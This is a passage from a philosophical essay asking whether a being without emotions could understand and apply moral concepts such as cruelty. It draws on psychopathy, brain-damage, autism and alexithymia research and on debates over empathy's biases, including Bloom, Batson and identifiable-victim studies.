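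Such cases refute the claim, which Koons attributes to McDowell, that people must share a community's concerns to follow its moral concepts. But McDowell is more cautious in the passage Koons quotes. He writes that predicting how a community will use a term without sharing its admiration presents "no difficulty", and doubts only that an outsider could do it without trying to make sense of the admiration. Harris could presumably make sense of other people's horror, since he had grown up among people who felt it and had feelings of his own, including the thrill he killed for. His case therefore leaves open whether a being that had never felt anything could make sense of horror.

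Koons takes a more useful example from Gopal Sreenivasan. A fiercely proud tribe believes itself superior to everyone else and calls some people "plonk", which implies that their interests count for no more than an animal's. An outsider can learn to use the word by studying what the tribe is proud of and how it expresses that pride, even though she thinks the tribe is wrong about being superior. A Vulcan could study human outrage in the same way. But the outsider has an advantage over the Vulcan because she has probably been proud of something herself.

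Koons also imagines humans in the Vulcan's position. In the example, Martians have an important moral concept that humans can't follow. Every so often a human does something that makes all the Martians nearby run away screaming and kill themselves, and humans can see no pattern in the acts that have this effect. Koons thinks that a human who is warned that she is about to do this ought to stop, and that it would be morally bad of her to answer "So what?" She can defer to someone who is able to apply the concept, even though she can't apply it herself. Similarly, a Vulcan could ask a human whether a plan would be cruel, if one was available.

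Deferring is harder when the advice conflicts with what one already thinks. In Koons's example, a Martian tells a human that she is obliged to kill her mother, and the human objects that this would be cruel, a concept the Martian can't follow. Koons thinks they can still argue by using reasons that both can consider without having the other's concept. The human can say that her mother doesn't want to die, and that when someone really wants something, this is a reason to let her have it.

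Some philosophers would deny that Harris made a real moral judgement. According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely thinks they ought to do something is moved, at least slightly, to do it. If Harris was not moved at all, he was using "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) starts from internalism and argues that this disposition to act must rest on something other than itself, as a glass's disposition to shatter rests on its microscopic structure, and that emotion is the best candidate. If so, a being without emotions could have no moral thoughts.

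The argument depends on internalism, which many philosophers reject and the paper does not defend. It is also hard to see why only an emotion could underlie a disposition to act. If Chalmers is right that judging something important can move a Vulcan to act, some state other than an emotion must make that possible.

Koons agrees with McDowell that a moral agent needs certain emotional responses, and says only that someone without them could still follow and apply moral concepts. He thinks such a person's own acts would not fall under those concepts. On this view, a Vulcan might be an excellent judge of cruelty, but if it freed a wombat from a trap, that would not be a kind act. This seems harsh if the Vulcan acted for the wombat's sake.

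Koons (2003) does not think that an agent needs any particular emotion. *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* describes a Tibetan monk who survived when Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in his monastery. He expressed deep sadness over the stain on the soldiers' souls, not over his dead colleagues. Other people would feel anger or bitterness, and none of these responses would be a mistake. Anger is also a fitting response to mere incompetence. So no single emotion picks out all wrongs and nothing else, and a person who never got angry could still respond to wrongs with other feelings, which a Vulcan lacks.

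### Classifying and explaining

A person who applies "cruel" correctly may still not understand why cruelty is wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills drew this distinction in a 2009 paper on moral testimony, using the example of Eleanor, who takes a trustworthy friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Hills thinks Eleanor may know that it is wrong without understanding why. To understand why, Eleanor would have to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself. She would also have to be able to do the same in similar cases.

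A Vulcan seems able to do much of this. If asked why the guard's lie about the pardon was cruel, it could answer that the prisoner's hope would make his disappointment worse, and that the guard lied to amuse himself. If the guard had instead misread a letter, the Vulcan could say that he was careless rather than cruel. Most people would accept these explanations. Hills does not mention feeling in the list of abilities, so an emotionless agent could both classify and explain whenever the explanation depended on facts it had learned.

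A Vulcan would probably do worse in two situations. The first is when an act is wrong because of how much it hurts someone, and nobody has described that hurt. Like the patients who had never felt pain, a Vulcan might judge only familiar hurts well. It might understand why mocking someone's stammer is cruel, but not why laughing at the first poem a shy man has ever shown anyone is cruel.

If someone kept asking why the prisoner's disappointment matters, the Vulcan could say that suffering is bad, but it would know this only second-hand, as Eleanor knows about meat. A human might be able to say only that having her hopes crushed is horrible, but she would be speaking from experience. The Vulcan could therefore understand why the lie is wrong, given that suffering is bad, without understanding why suffering is bad.

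Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni imagine a creature that makes evaluative judgements without having emotions, and suggest that it misses the point of making them. Blaiklock allows that such a creature might apply evaluative concepts correctly, and might even know that shame is the appropriate response to a shameful act, but argues that it couldn't see why, because it wouldn't know what it is like to value anything.

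The philosopher Peter Goldie made a stronger claim about single emotions. He imagined a woman who has never been afraid but knows that the ice is dangerous, because she knows that it merits fear. Goldie thought she would understand the danger in a new way once she felt fear. Blaiklock replies that the woman can sometimes make up for a missing emotion by imagining it. Someone who has never grieved can work out a good deal about grief by imagining the death of a person she loves. On this view, only a being with no emotions at all, such as a Vulcan, would lack what it needs to imagine a missing emotion.

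Blaiklock assumes that an evaluative concept applies if and only if a certain emotional response is appropriate. This fits some concepts better than others. Someone who doesn't see why a person would be ashamed of an act has clearly missed something about its being shameful. But cruelty is mainly about what happens to the victim, and the monk's sadness suggests that onlookers can respond to it in many ways. So a Vulcan might understand "cruel" better than "shameful" or "embarrassing".

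### Prisoners and playground rules

Psychopathy is the most studied case of reduced moral emotion. Psychologists usually diagnose it with a checklist of 20 items, such as callousness, lack of remorse and impulsiveness, each scored from 0 to 2 using an interview and the person's records. They generally count adults who score 30 or more as psychopathic and those who score below 20 as not.

*Caring and the Apprehension of Value* (Quigley, 2015) describes the best-known study. In 1995, James Blair compared 10 imprisoned psychopaths with 10 other prisoners. Both groups heard eight short stories about children. In four, a child hit another child, pulled another child's hair, smashed a piano or broke a swing. In the other four, a boy wore a skirt, two children talked in class, a child walked out without permission, or a child turned his back on the teacher. Blair asked whether each act was acceptable,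 how bad it was and why, and whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it.

Even young children usually say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it but hitting is not. The psychopaths tended to say that neither was fine. This mistake is surprising because someone who saw morality as just another set of rules should have said that the teacher could permit hitting as well. Blair suggested that the prisoners condemned everything because they wanted to show that they had reformed. A second study, with 20 psychopaths and 20 other prisoners, had broadly the same results.

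When the psychopaths explained why an act was wrong, they referred to the rules far more often than to anyone's welfare. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) sets out the popular but disputed explanation that they don't empathise with victims and so don't see suffering as a reason against an act even when an authority permits it. Quigley concludes that psychopaths tend to know which acts morality forbids but have trouble understanding that rules against harming exist to protect people. If so, they would have some moral knowledge but limited moral understanding by Hills's standard. They might not see, for example, why it is right to grab a child by the hair to stop her walking in front of a car.

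But the prisoners might also have talked about rules because they were trying to look reformed. To get around this problem, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, told 109 imprisoned offenders that the community regarded only half of a set of acts as moral violations, and asked them to say which, so condemning everything would not help. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. According to May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, those components were emotional deficits and antisocial traits, both of which were associated with worse performance.

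The last detail matters because a Vulcan shares psychopaths' lack of emotion but not their criminal records, so the study doesn't support the idea that emotional deficits make no difference. The offenders' task was also to identify what society condemns, which an anthropologist could do for a society whose morality she rejects. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

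The difference between moral and conventional rules is also less clear than Blair's test assumes. May cites a study in which most participants thought that physically abusing military trainees was very bad, but only if government policy prohibited it. They apparently regarded the abuse as a moral matter, even though their judgment depended on what an authority had prohibited. Unusual answers on the test may therefore not mean that someone is confused about morality.

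*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Some studies used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Others used tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which rank reasons from self-interest up to universal principles. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the differences in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the reasoning tests, where it was not statistically significant. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, so even the small overall figure may be too high.

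Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence against a pronounced moral deficit, and it counts against the popular image of psychopaths as having no idea what morality is. It is weaker evidence about people with severe emotional deficits, because fewer than a tenth of the participants came from forensic samples and most of the rest were students or members of the public who varied in psychopathic traits. The researchers found no significant difference between types of sample, but most of the forensic samples were small. They also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of unusual judgement, although many moral philosophers would defend that choice.

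In a separate analysis of about 4,300 people, those with more psychopathic traits tended to consider harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17) less relevant to morality. The correlation for loyalty (−0.07) was not significant. The correlation for harm did not differ significantly from the others, so these results are only weak evidence that psychopathy affects concern about harm in particular.

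*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) found that, in community samples, psychopathic traits clearly affected judgements about frightening people but made little difference to judgements about physically hurting them. Cardinale and Marsh argue that standard dilemmas miss this effect because people can answer them by reasoning from abstract principles. Psychopaths are also worse at recognising fear, which suggests that a missing emotion may distort judgement about wrongs that involve that emotion and leave other moral judgements largely intact. If the same pattern held for a Vulcan, the difficulty would extend to wrongs involving any emotion.

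Another possibility is that psychopaths judge much as other people do but act differently. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues found that French students with strong psychopathic traits differed from other students in what they would choose to do in a dilemma, but not in what they judged acceptable.

### Adults with prefrontal damage

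Some people lose part of their emotional life after learning right from wrong in the usual way. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. One of them, whom he called Elliot, had been a successful businessman before a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. Afterwards his intelligence was normal and he did well on a Kohlberg-style test of moral reasoning, but he could not keep a job and made a series of ruinous decisions. He told Damasio that topics that had once stirred strong feelings in him no longer did.

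Damasio proposed that bodily feelings normally mark some options as bad before people have thought them through. Without these "somatic markers", Elliot could list the options but could not settle on a sensible one. This suggests that his problem was more with decisions and motivation than with moral concepts.

In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage to this region on a larger set of dilemmas. The patients gave normal answers to most kinds of dilemma, but they were more willing than others to approve of killing one person with their own hands to save several, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. May notes that other teams found the same tendency in patients with similar damage and in patients with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often blunts emotion.

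May takes these studies to support the view that moral judgement can continue when emotion is blunted. The patients disagreed with most people about the footbridge case, but they were still using moral concepts, and a utilitarian would say they got it right. Their unusual answers could also come from paying less attention to the victim, since damage to an "emotional" area of the brain may affect thinking too.

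Elliot and the other patients, like adults who lose their fear, could draw on what they had learned before the damage, so they are weak evidence about Vulcans. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and others reported on two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly and did not learn from punishment, despite normal basic intelligence. The same is true of patients injured as adults, but these two also did poorly on tests of social and moral reasoning, which the others did not. Two patients can't establish much, but the contrast fits the idea that people need emotion to acquire moral understanding and can keep much of it afterwards without emotion.

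### Alexithymia and autism

People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions. A man with alexithymia might notice a tight chest and a racing heart before an exam and not realise that he is anxious. In 2014, Indrajeet Patil and Giorgia Silani reported that people with more pronounced alexithymia were more willing to sacrifice one person for several in emotionally upsetting dilemmas, and that their lower concern for the victim explained this. The result resembles Koenigs's, but people with alexithymia can have emotions they don't recognise, so it may show how difficulty reading one's own feelings affects moral judgement rather than how lacking them does.

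Autism has been important in this debate because it seems to be the reverse of psychopathy. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others think and feel, but they are not especially callous or aggressive. May cites a study by Blair in which autistic children distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that some autistic people have strong moral concern that does not come from empathy. They want to do what there is reason to do, and they often work out explicit rules for treating others well. Psychopaths can be skilled at reading people but show no such concern. Kennett concluded that Kant was closer to the truth than Hume, and that a concern to act on reasons is the core of moral agency.

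If she is right, a Vulcan who cared about acting on reasons might be a moral agent too. But her examples involve trouble with cognitive empathy much more than a lack of emotion. Autistic people feel pleasure, fear and affection, and many are very distressed when they learn that someone is suffering. An autistic woman who doesn't notice that a friend is upset, and feels terrible when she finds out, shows that people can have moral concern even when they have difficulty reading others. Her concern for doing right may still depend heavily on her feelings.

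None of the groups lacks all affect, and each differs from a Vulcan in its own way.

| Group | What is typically reduced | What typically remains | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Fear, guilt and concern for others | Anger, excitement and pleasure | Childhood |
| Prefrontal damage in adults | Feelings that guide decisions | Some emotions, and what earlier emotions taught | After a normal upbringing |
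| Alexithymia | Recognising one's own emotions | At least some of the emotions themselves | Varies |
| Autism | Working out what others think and feel | One's own emotions, often including distress at suffering | Early childhood |
| Philosophical Vulcan | All affect | Perception, thought and action | Always |

Psychopaths also have other deficits, and are often impulsive, easily distracted and deluded about their own importance. May repeats one psychopath's story of breaking into a house and beating the old man who found him there because the man wouldn't stop screaming. The psychopath then lay down for a rest and slept until the police woke him. Lack of compassion can explain the beating, but not why he stayed there to rest. *Rational, emotional, or both* found that four components of psychopathy were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways. An overall score can therefore hide effects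 that cancel out, and researchers can't easily tell what the emotional part contributes. A Vulcan could be patient, attentive and realistic about itself, which might spare it many of the psychopath's mistakes.

### Learning with emotion and judging without it

May thinks that emotion may be necessary for normal moral development and for moral motivation, but not for mature moral judgement. Much of his case rests on experiments in which emotion alone had little effect on adults' judgements. Some researchers have exposed people to a bad smell or a dirty desk and then asked for their moral opinions, expecting disgust to make them harsher. In one experiment using hypnosis, both groups thought a case of bribery was wrong, with disgusted participants rating its wrongness at 91 out of 100 and the others at 79. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 51 such experiments with more than 5,000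 participants, the average effect was very small, and it disappeared in the unpublished ones.

These results count against the idea that a feeling of disgust can make someone judge an innocent act to be wrong. They don't show that people could judge without any feelings, because the experiments added an irrelevant emotion, such as disgust at a dirty desk while judging bribery, and didn't remove the relevant ones. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* makes a similar point, that something can be necessary for moral thought without being sufficient for it.

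May thinks psychopathy might show that children need emotion to become fully competent with moral concepts, though even this is hard to establish. On his account, small children have to start learning about morality before they can reason well. They can't attend to everything, and emotions such as compassion and guilt direct their attention to what matters, such as a crying child rather than a toy. A child without these emotions misses many moral lessons. Adults depend less on emotion to guide them because they can reason about harm and intention, often without being aware of it.

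If emotion only helps children notice things, a Vulcan could perhaps find a substitute. A Vulcan that began life with an adult's intelligence could notice the same things deliberately or have a teacher point them out. But if children also learn through emotion why suffering matters, pointing things out would not be enough. The two adults injured in infancy fit both explanations, since they might have missed the lessons or lacked something they needed to understand them.

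The teacher matters because every person in these studies grew up among people with ordinary emotions. A psychopath has heard "cruel" since childhood from people who cared about what they were describing, along with their praise, blame and corrections. A Vulcan raised in a human family would have the same help, and might learn the word as the outsider learns "plonk". On a planet where nobody had ever felt anything, there would be no suffering for the word to describe, and no one to correct a Vulcan who used it wrongly when talking about an octopus.

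## How emotion directs attention and skews the weighing of interests

Emotion affects which interests people consider and how much weight they give them, and some critics of empathy think it is a poor guide to both. A Vulcan that had learned the word "cruel" from a human family might still need someone to point out an octopus in a cooking pot, but most people wouldn't. A cook who heard something thrashing would feel alarm before she thought about octopuses, and she would keep looking until she knew what it was. Her alarm might also keep her from noticing the crabs in the sink.

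### Whether fear is evidence of danger

On the "perceptual" view, having an emotion is something like seeing a value. A driver who sees a car in the outside lane has a good reason to believe a car is there, and needs no further argument. On this view, a walker who fears a bull in a farmer's field has the same kind of reason to believe she is in danger. Her fear could mislead her, as her eyes could in bad light. The view is attractive because beliefs about value have to start somewhere, and they could start with emotions. Kauppinen names Christine Tappolet's 2016 book as the most thorough defence of emotion's positive role in knowledge.

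The philosopher Michael Brady thinks the perceptual view gives emotion too much credit in one way and too little in another. In *Emotional Insight* (2016), he summarises an argument that goes roughly like this.

1. Someone who sees a car does not normally look for further reasons to believe that it is there.
2. Someone who fears a bull does look for reasons. Fear keeps her attention on the animal, and she checks its horns and the distance to the gate.
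3. Once she has found out what makes the bull dangerous, her fear adds nothing to her grounds for thinking so.
4. So the fear was never evidence of danger. At most it stood in for the evidence until she found some.

The third step doesn't establish the fourth. A falling barometer in the morning is evidence of rain, even though it adds little once it is pouring. People also double-check what they see, as drivers do before overtaking, so seeing and fearing may differ only in degree. But Brady could be wrong about evidence and still be right that emotions make people look for reasons.

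Brady thinks the perceptual view gives emotion too little credit. A walker who trusts a warning sign on a gate knows that the bull in the field is dangerous, but not why. If she is afraid, she wants to find out what makes it dangerous. Pity can have the same effect on a vet, who keeps wondering how a dog came to be so thin. So Brady holds that emotion can lead people towards moral understanding even when it proves nothing.

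Emotion can also lead people away from understanding. In *Emotional Insight*, a review of Brady's book, Monteleone describes a dangerous driver who gets angry when someone honks at him. His anger holds his attention and sets him looking for reasons to blame the other person. Brady accepts that people tend to look for reasons that confirm what they already feel, and says that they need good habits of attention to counteract this. In *Attention, Emotion, and Evaluative Understanding*, Monteleone (2017) concludes that emotional attention on its own harms understanding, and that it helps only people with the right skills and motives.

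That seems the safer conclusion, and it leaves emotion with a smaller but still important role in choosing what to think carefully about. A harbour has more animals than anyone could investigate. A Vulcan could choose among them by following a rule, such as checking on any animal that moves suddenly. The rule would miss a crab that was suffering quietly, but most people wouldn't feel pity for that crab either.

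### Bloom and Prinz on empathy

The best-known attack on emotion as a guide to other people's interests is about empathy in particular. The psychologist Paul Bloom made it in a 2014 essay and a 2016 book, both called *Against Empathy*. In the essay, Bloom (2014) explains that he means affective empathy. The philosopher Jesse Prinz published similar criticisms in 2011, but he does not want people to judge without emotion. He thinks that moral judgements consist of emotional responses such as anger and guilt, and that sharing other people's feelings is a bad way to arrive at those responses.

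Bloom and Prinz say that empathy is biased towards people who are near or similar to us, insensitive to how many are affected, and easy for others to steer. Each claim needs its own test, because one could be true and another false.

### Favouring the near and similar

In 1995, Daniel Batson and his colleagues published two experiments on whether empathy makes people unfair. In one, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a charity's waiting list, and could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. The researchers told half the participants to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how Sheri felt. About a third of the objective listeners moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who imagined her feelings.

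That is a large difference, but Sheri and the other children were all strangers to the participants, so it is not quite evidence that empathy favours people who are close or similar to us. Sheri's advantage was that participants had heard her story. The experiment also had no group that listened without instructions, so we can't tell whether imagining Sheri's feelings made people less fair than usual or trying to be objective made them fairer.

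In the other experiment, participants assigned workers to tasks, and some of those who felt empathy for one worker favoured that worker. They agreed with everyone else that this was less fair and less moral. So empathy changed what they did without changing their view of what was right. This is a problem for anyone who relies on empathy to allocate medicine, but it doesn't show that empathy distorts moral understanding.

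Other studies test more directly whether emotion skews how people weigh others' interests. In 2010, Grit Hein and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 football fans while they watched a fan of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks. The anterior insula, which is often active when people see others in pain, responded more strongly when the victim supported the participant's team. The stronger this response, the more willing a fan was to take half of the shocks himself. The sample was very small, and insula activity is only a rough sign of empathy.

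There is good evidence that people favour their own group when giving to charity. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, tested 1,403 Americans online and found a preference for helping people in their own group of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58). But the study measured choices rather than emotions, and donors may favour their compatriots because they think they owe them more.

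More empathetic people do not seem to be more biased, which is evidence against empathy itself causing the bias. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, studied 119 effective altruists (who try to do as much good as possible with what they give), 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the public. In all three groups, people with higher empathy scores were more inclined to think that helping should not depend on how close the recipient is. Among the effective altruists and the organ donors, those with higher scores also chose effective charities over ineffective ones more often.

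Bloom can fairly answer that the study's empathy score is a poor measure of how much someone shares others' pain and comes close to measuring the compassion he recommends. The researchers built the score from measures of concern for others, awareness of one's own emotions, and low psychopathy, and dropped a measure of empathy towards outsiders because it fitted poorly with the rest. The study is better evidence against the idea that impartial people are cold. The organ donors showed more concern for others than the public did, while the effective altruists did not differ significantly from the public in concern and were worse at identifying emotions in written statements. Both groups gave away far more of their income than the public did.

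### Losing count

Suppose a person's concern grows as the square root of the number of people she could help. Nobody has shown that concern follows exactly this rule, but assuming it does makes the charge about numbers easier to examine.

| People helped | Total concern | Concern per person |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

A hundred victims move her only 10 times as much as one. If saving one person costs $1,000 and saving 100 costs $10,000, she feels the same concern per dollar in both cases, although the second option saves ten times as many people per dollar. Her concern also depends on how someone describes the victims. If a charity tells her about 100 people in one town, her concern is 10. If it tells her about four villages of 25 people and she responds to each separately, her concern is 4 × 5 = 20 for the same number of people.

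The best-known experiments compared how people respond to one identified victim and to statistics about many. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others read that food shortages were affecting millions of people in several African countries. In the first study, with 121 people, half of each group had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In the fourth, with 165 people, some had first done calculations and others had written down how words such as "baby" made them feel.

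| Average gift out of $5 | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study 1, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Study 1, after the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Study 4, after describing feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Study 4, after calculating | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Rokia received more than twice as much as the millions did when people hadn't been given the lesson. The lesson made the two amounts almost equal, but only because people gave less to Rokia. In a third study, with 159 people, showing the statistics alongside Rokia's photograph reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. Small and colleagues thought that deliberation had weakened people's sympathy for one child without creating any for the rest.

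The evidence that sympathy was responsible is thin, even in the original paper. In the first study, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Type of victim explained only about 6% of the variation in gifts (partial eta squared of 0.06).

*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) later repeated the first and third studies with hypothetical donations and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the effect of identifying the victim as 0.000 on the same scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.003. Real money might have made a difference, because promising imaginary dollars costs nothing. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a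 related study from 2005, this time with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, it found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

The identifiable victim effect is therefore now a weak basis for claiming that empathy makes people ignore numbers. But the failed replications don't show that people take numbers into account. Maier and colleagues suggested that their participants were simply insensitive to how many people needed help. If people would give as much for one girl as for millions, they are ignoring numbers, but we can't attribute this to their feelings for the girl.

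There are also explanations that don't involve empathy. People often respond to proportions, so ten deaths seem terrible in a village of 200 but negligible in a country of many millions. Someone could make this mistake without feeling any emotion.

Calm counting can correct this mistake, whatever its cause. Someone who works out that one programme would save one person and another would save 100 can ignore her feeling that the second is only 10 times as important. She can also notice that four villages of 25 people have as many people in total as one town of 100.

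She can't learn why one victim matters by counting. If saving one person has value *w*, and each person counts equally, then saving 100 has value 100*w*. But she can't derive *w* or the premise that each person counts equally from arithmetic, and if *w* is zero, so is 100*w*. A Vulcan at the rock pool could count twenty dying trout and one injured octopus perfectly and still not know how to compare a trout's suffering with an octopus's. The Vulcan could ask someone who knows what suffering is like, but that person would also need something other than counting to make the comparison.

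### Steering by stories and pictures

In Guernica's *The trouble with empathy*, Bloom warns that the story of one person's suffering could lead a country into a war that kills millions. The American Scholar's *Against Empathy* cites his example of the Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting, after which people sent the survivors gifts worth millions of dollars. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Against Empathy* describes how charity fundraisers deliberately use empathy by giving donors virtual-reality headsets that show a refugee camp in Lebanon. Prinz adds that people empathise more readily with cute victims.

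Most of this evidence consists of striking anecdotes, even though the critics who rely on it argue that striking stories mislead people. Batson's waiting-list experiment is better evidence. The researchers changed who got help just by telling participants how to listen, and a fundraiser or a politician could do the same.

But emotion can also direct someone's attention to what she ought to have noticed. Kauppinen (2016), in *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, recalls the photographs of a drowned Syrian boy on a Turkish beach in September 2015. Many Europeans already knew that large numbers of refugees were risking their lives, but they demanded action only after seeing the pictures. Kauppinen doesn't think governments should base immigration policy on how people feel about one dead child. The pictures could still prompt people to ask what the alternatives were, which is roughly the role Brady gives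 to emotion.

Other influences on judgment share this weakness with empathy. A politician who wanted a war could frighten voters with a misleading estimate of the enemy's weapons, and the voters who are best with numbers might be the most impressed.

### Correcting one's own viewpoint

The philosopher Heidi Maibom thinks critics of empathy forget how biased people are without it. In *The danger of ethics without empathy*, she says the disagreement depends on whether we can truly understand what matters to other people, and what harms them, without empathising with them. For example, she begins to think that caging animals is wrong when she empathises with their suffering. In her 2022 book *The Space Between*, she argues that everyone starts with their own partial viewpoint, and that taking up other people's viewpoints helps correct it.

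A landlord deciding whether to evict a tenant may be calm and still think of the eviction mainly as a way to end a run of late payments. If he imagines packing up a child's bedroom with nowhere to take the boxes, he may give the tenant's interests more weight. Bloom compares empathy with an impartial ideal, while Maibom compares it with ordinary self-absorption. Empathy may do badly in the first comparison and well in the second. Batson's participants had nothing to gain or lose from the order of the waiting list, so his experiment didn't compare empathy with self-interest.

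Bloom could reply that the landlord only needs cognitive empathy. That may be enough for someone who already cares about the tenant, but a landlord who doesn't care could work out everything she would lose and evict her anyway. Imagining another viewpoint also has to be done accurately to correct a bias, and experiments have found that telling people to take someone's perspective does not reliably make them more accurate. Even if the landlord imagines the tenant's viewpoint correctly, he may forget the neighbours she keeps awake.

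In *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, Antti Kauppinen (2013) proposes a way to deal with several viewpoints at once. He illustrates the problem with a beggar who politely asks a rich man for a coin and resents being refused. Someone who empathises with the beggar will resent the rich man, but someone who empathises with the rich man, who has worked hard and thinks charity discourages self-reliance, may resent the beggar. A bystander who empathises with both will feel torn. She could end her discomfort by joining the rich man for cocktails, but that wouldn't make her any fairer.

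Kauppinen thinks we should regulate our empathy by reference to an ideal, such as Adam Smith's impartial spectator, reducing it for people who are close to us or like us and increasing it for those who are distant or different. The idea comes partly from David Hume, who noticed that we sympathise more with our countrymen than with foreigners but still approve equally of the same virtues in England and China.

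Prinz objects that people rarely take up such a viewpoint, and that nobody can empathise with everyone in need. Kauppinen answers that they don't have to. People can empathise impartially with those affected in a few simple cases, such as victims of cheating, and form a general rule against it. They can then apply the rule to a fraud with a million victims without trying to feel each victim's anger. He argues that even our regard for justice depends on empathy, because empathy makes us approve of rules that serve other people.

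This is a reasonable answer, but anyone who gives it concedes much of Bloom's argument. If rules settle the large cases, empathy doesn't guide those decisions, even if nobody would have adopted the rules without it. Where the rules come from is still disputed. Kauppinen's account has the advantage of explaining why anyone would care about the rules, though Prinz thinks children can learn to care from their parents' anger and punishments.

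Kauppinen cites studies by Eran Halperin and his colleagues as evidence that people can regulate empathy. The researchers showed Israelis a presentation designed to make them angry with Palestinians. They asked some participants to respond like scientists, in a cold and detached way. Those participants reported less anger than the others and more support for conciliatory policies. In a follow-up experiment about the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership, a similar effect was still present five months later.

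But these studies may support detachment more than they support empathy. Participants were told to be cold, and they may have become less angry without feeling anything more for Palestinians. Kauppinen himself thinks increased empathy for the other side was the less likely result. Roth, Shane and Kanat-Maymon (2016), in *Empathising with the enemy*, offer some evidence for a warmer kind of regulation. They surveyed Jewish Israelis, 298 of them in the first study, about how they handled negative emotions. Exploring those emotions was associated with empathy and support for humanitarian aid to Gaza, while reinterpreting the situation to feel less of them was not. Because this is a correlation between self-reports, it can't show that exploring anger makes people more generous.

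### How calm reasoning can mislead

The rich man's calm argument about self-reliance also saves him a coin. People can reason their way to a convenient conclusion without obvious emotion, and they sometimes regulate their feelings for the same purpose. In 2011, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne reported that people felt less compassion for a group of children than for a single child, but only when they expected to be asked for a donation. They concluded that people suppress their feelings when helping many victims threatens to be costly. If so, some of the insensitivity to numbers that Bloom blames on empathy comes from people detaching themselves from empathy. Cameron's *Empathy regulation, prosociality, and moral judgment* reviews later evidence that people's motives shape how much empathy they feel, including in large disasters.

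How people detach themselves also matters. Maibom (2019), in *Empathy and Emotion Regulation*, argues that people often detach themselves by dehumanising the sufferer or playing down her pain, and that strong emotion regulation can remove the motive to help. A farmhand who tells himself that pigs don't mind the cold will feel calmer, but he will judge their interests less accurately.

Deliberation seems to affect people differently depending on what they already value. Small and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which participants decided whether people with AIDS deserved subsidised drugs. When a distracting task kept participants from thinking carefully, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients whom they blamed for their illness. Without the distraction, conservatives still gave less to these patients, but liberals, whose principles were against treating them differently,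 helped them as much as the others.

Law and colleagues found similarly mixed results. Among effective altruists and organ donors, better reasoners chose more effective charities. But among effective altruists and the public, better reasoners gave away a smaller share of their income. The researchers suggest that reasoning may sometimes draw attention to other uses for the money. In the same analysis, higher empathy scores were never associated with significantly less giving of any kind.

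These findings don't mean that reasoning and empathy are equally biased. Someone who suspects an error in her arithmetic can redo the sum or ask a friend to check it, but it is harder to check whether she feels enough for strangers. The philosopher Ingmar Persson therefore wants reason to direct empathy. In *Morality from Compassion*, a review of Persson's book, Marshall (2022) explains that Persson compares our bias towards people near us with our bias towards the near future. Someone who keeps spending her pension on holidays should think more carefully about her old age, but it would be odd to advise her to stop caring about herself.

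### Whether "rational compassion" is detached

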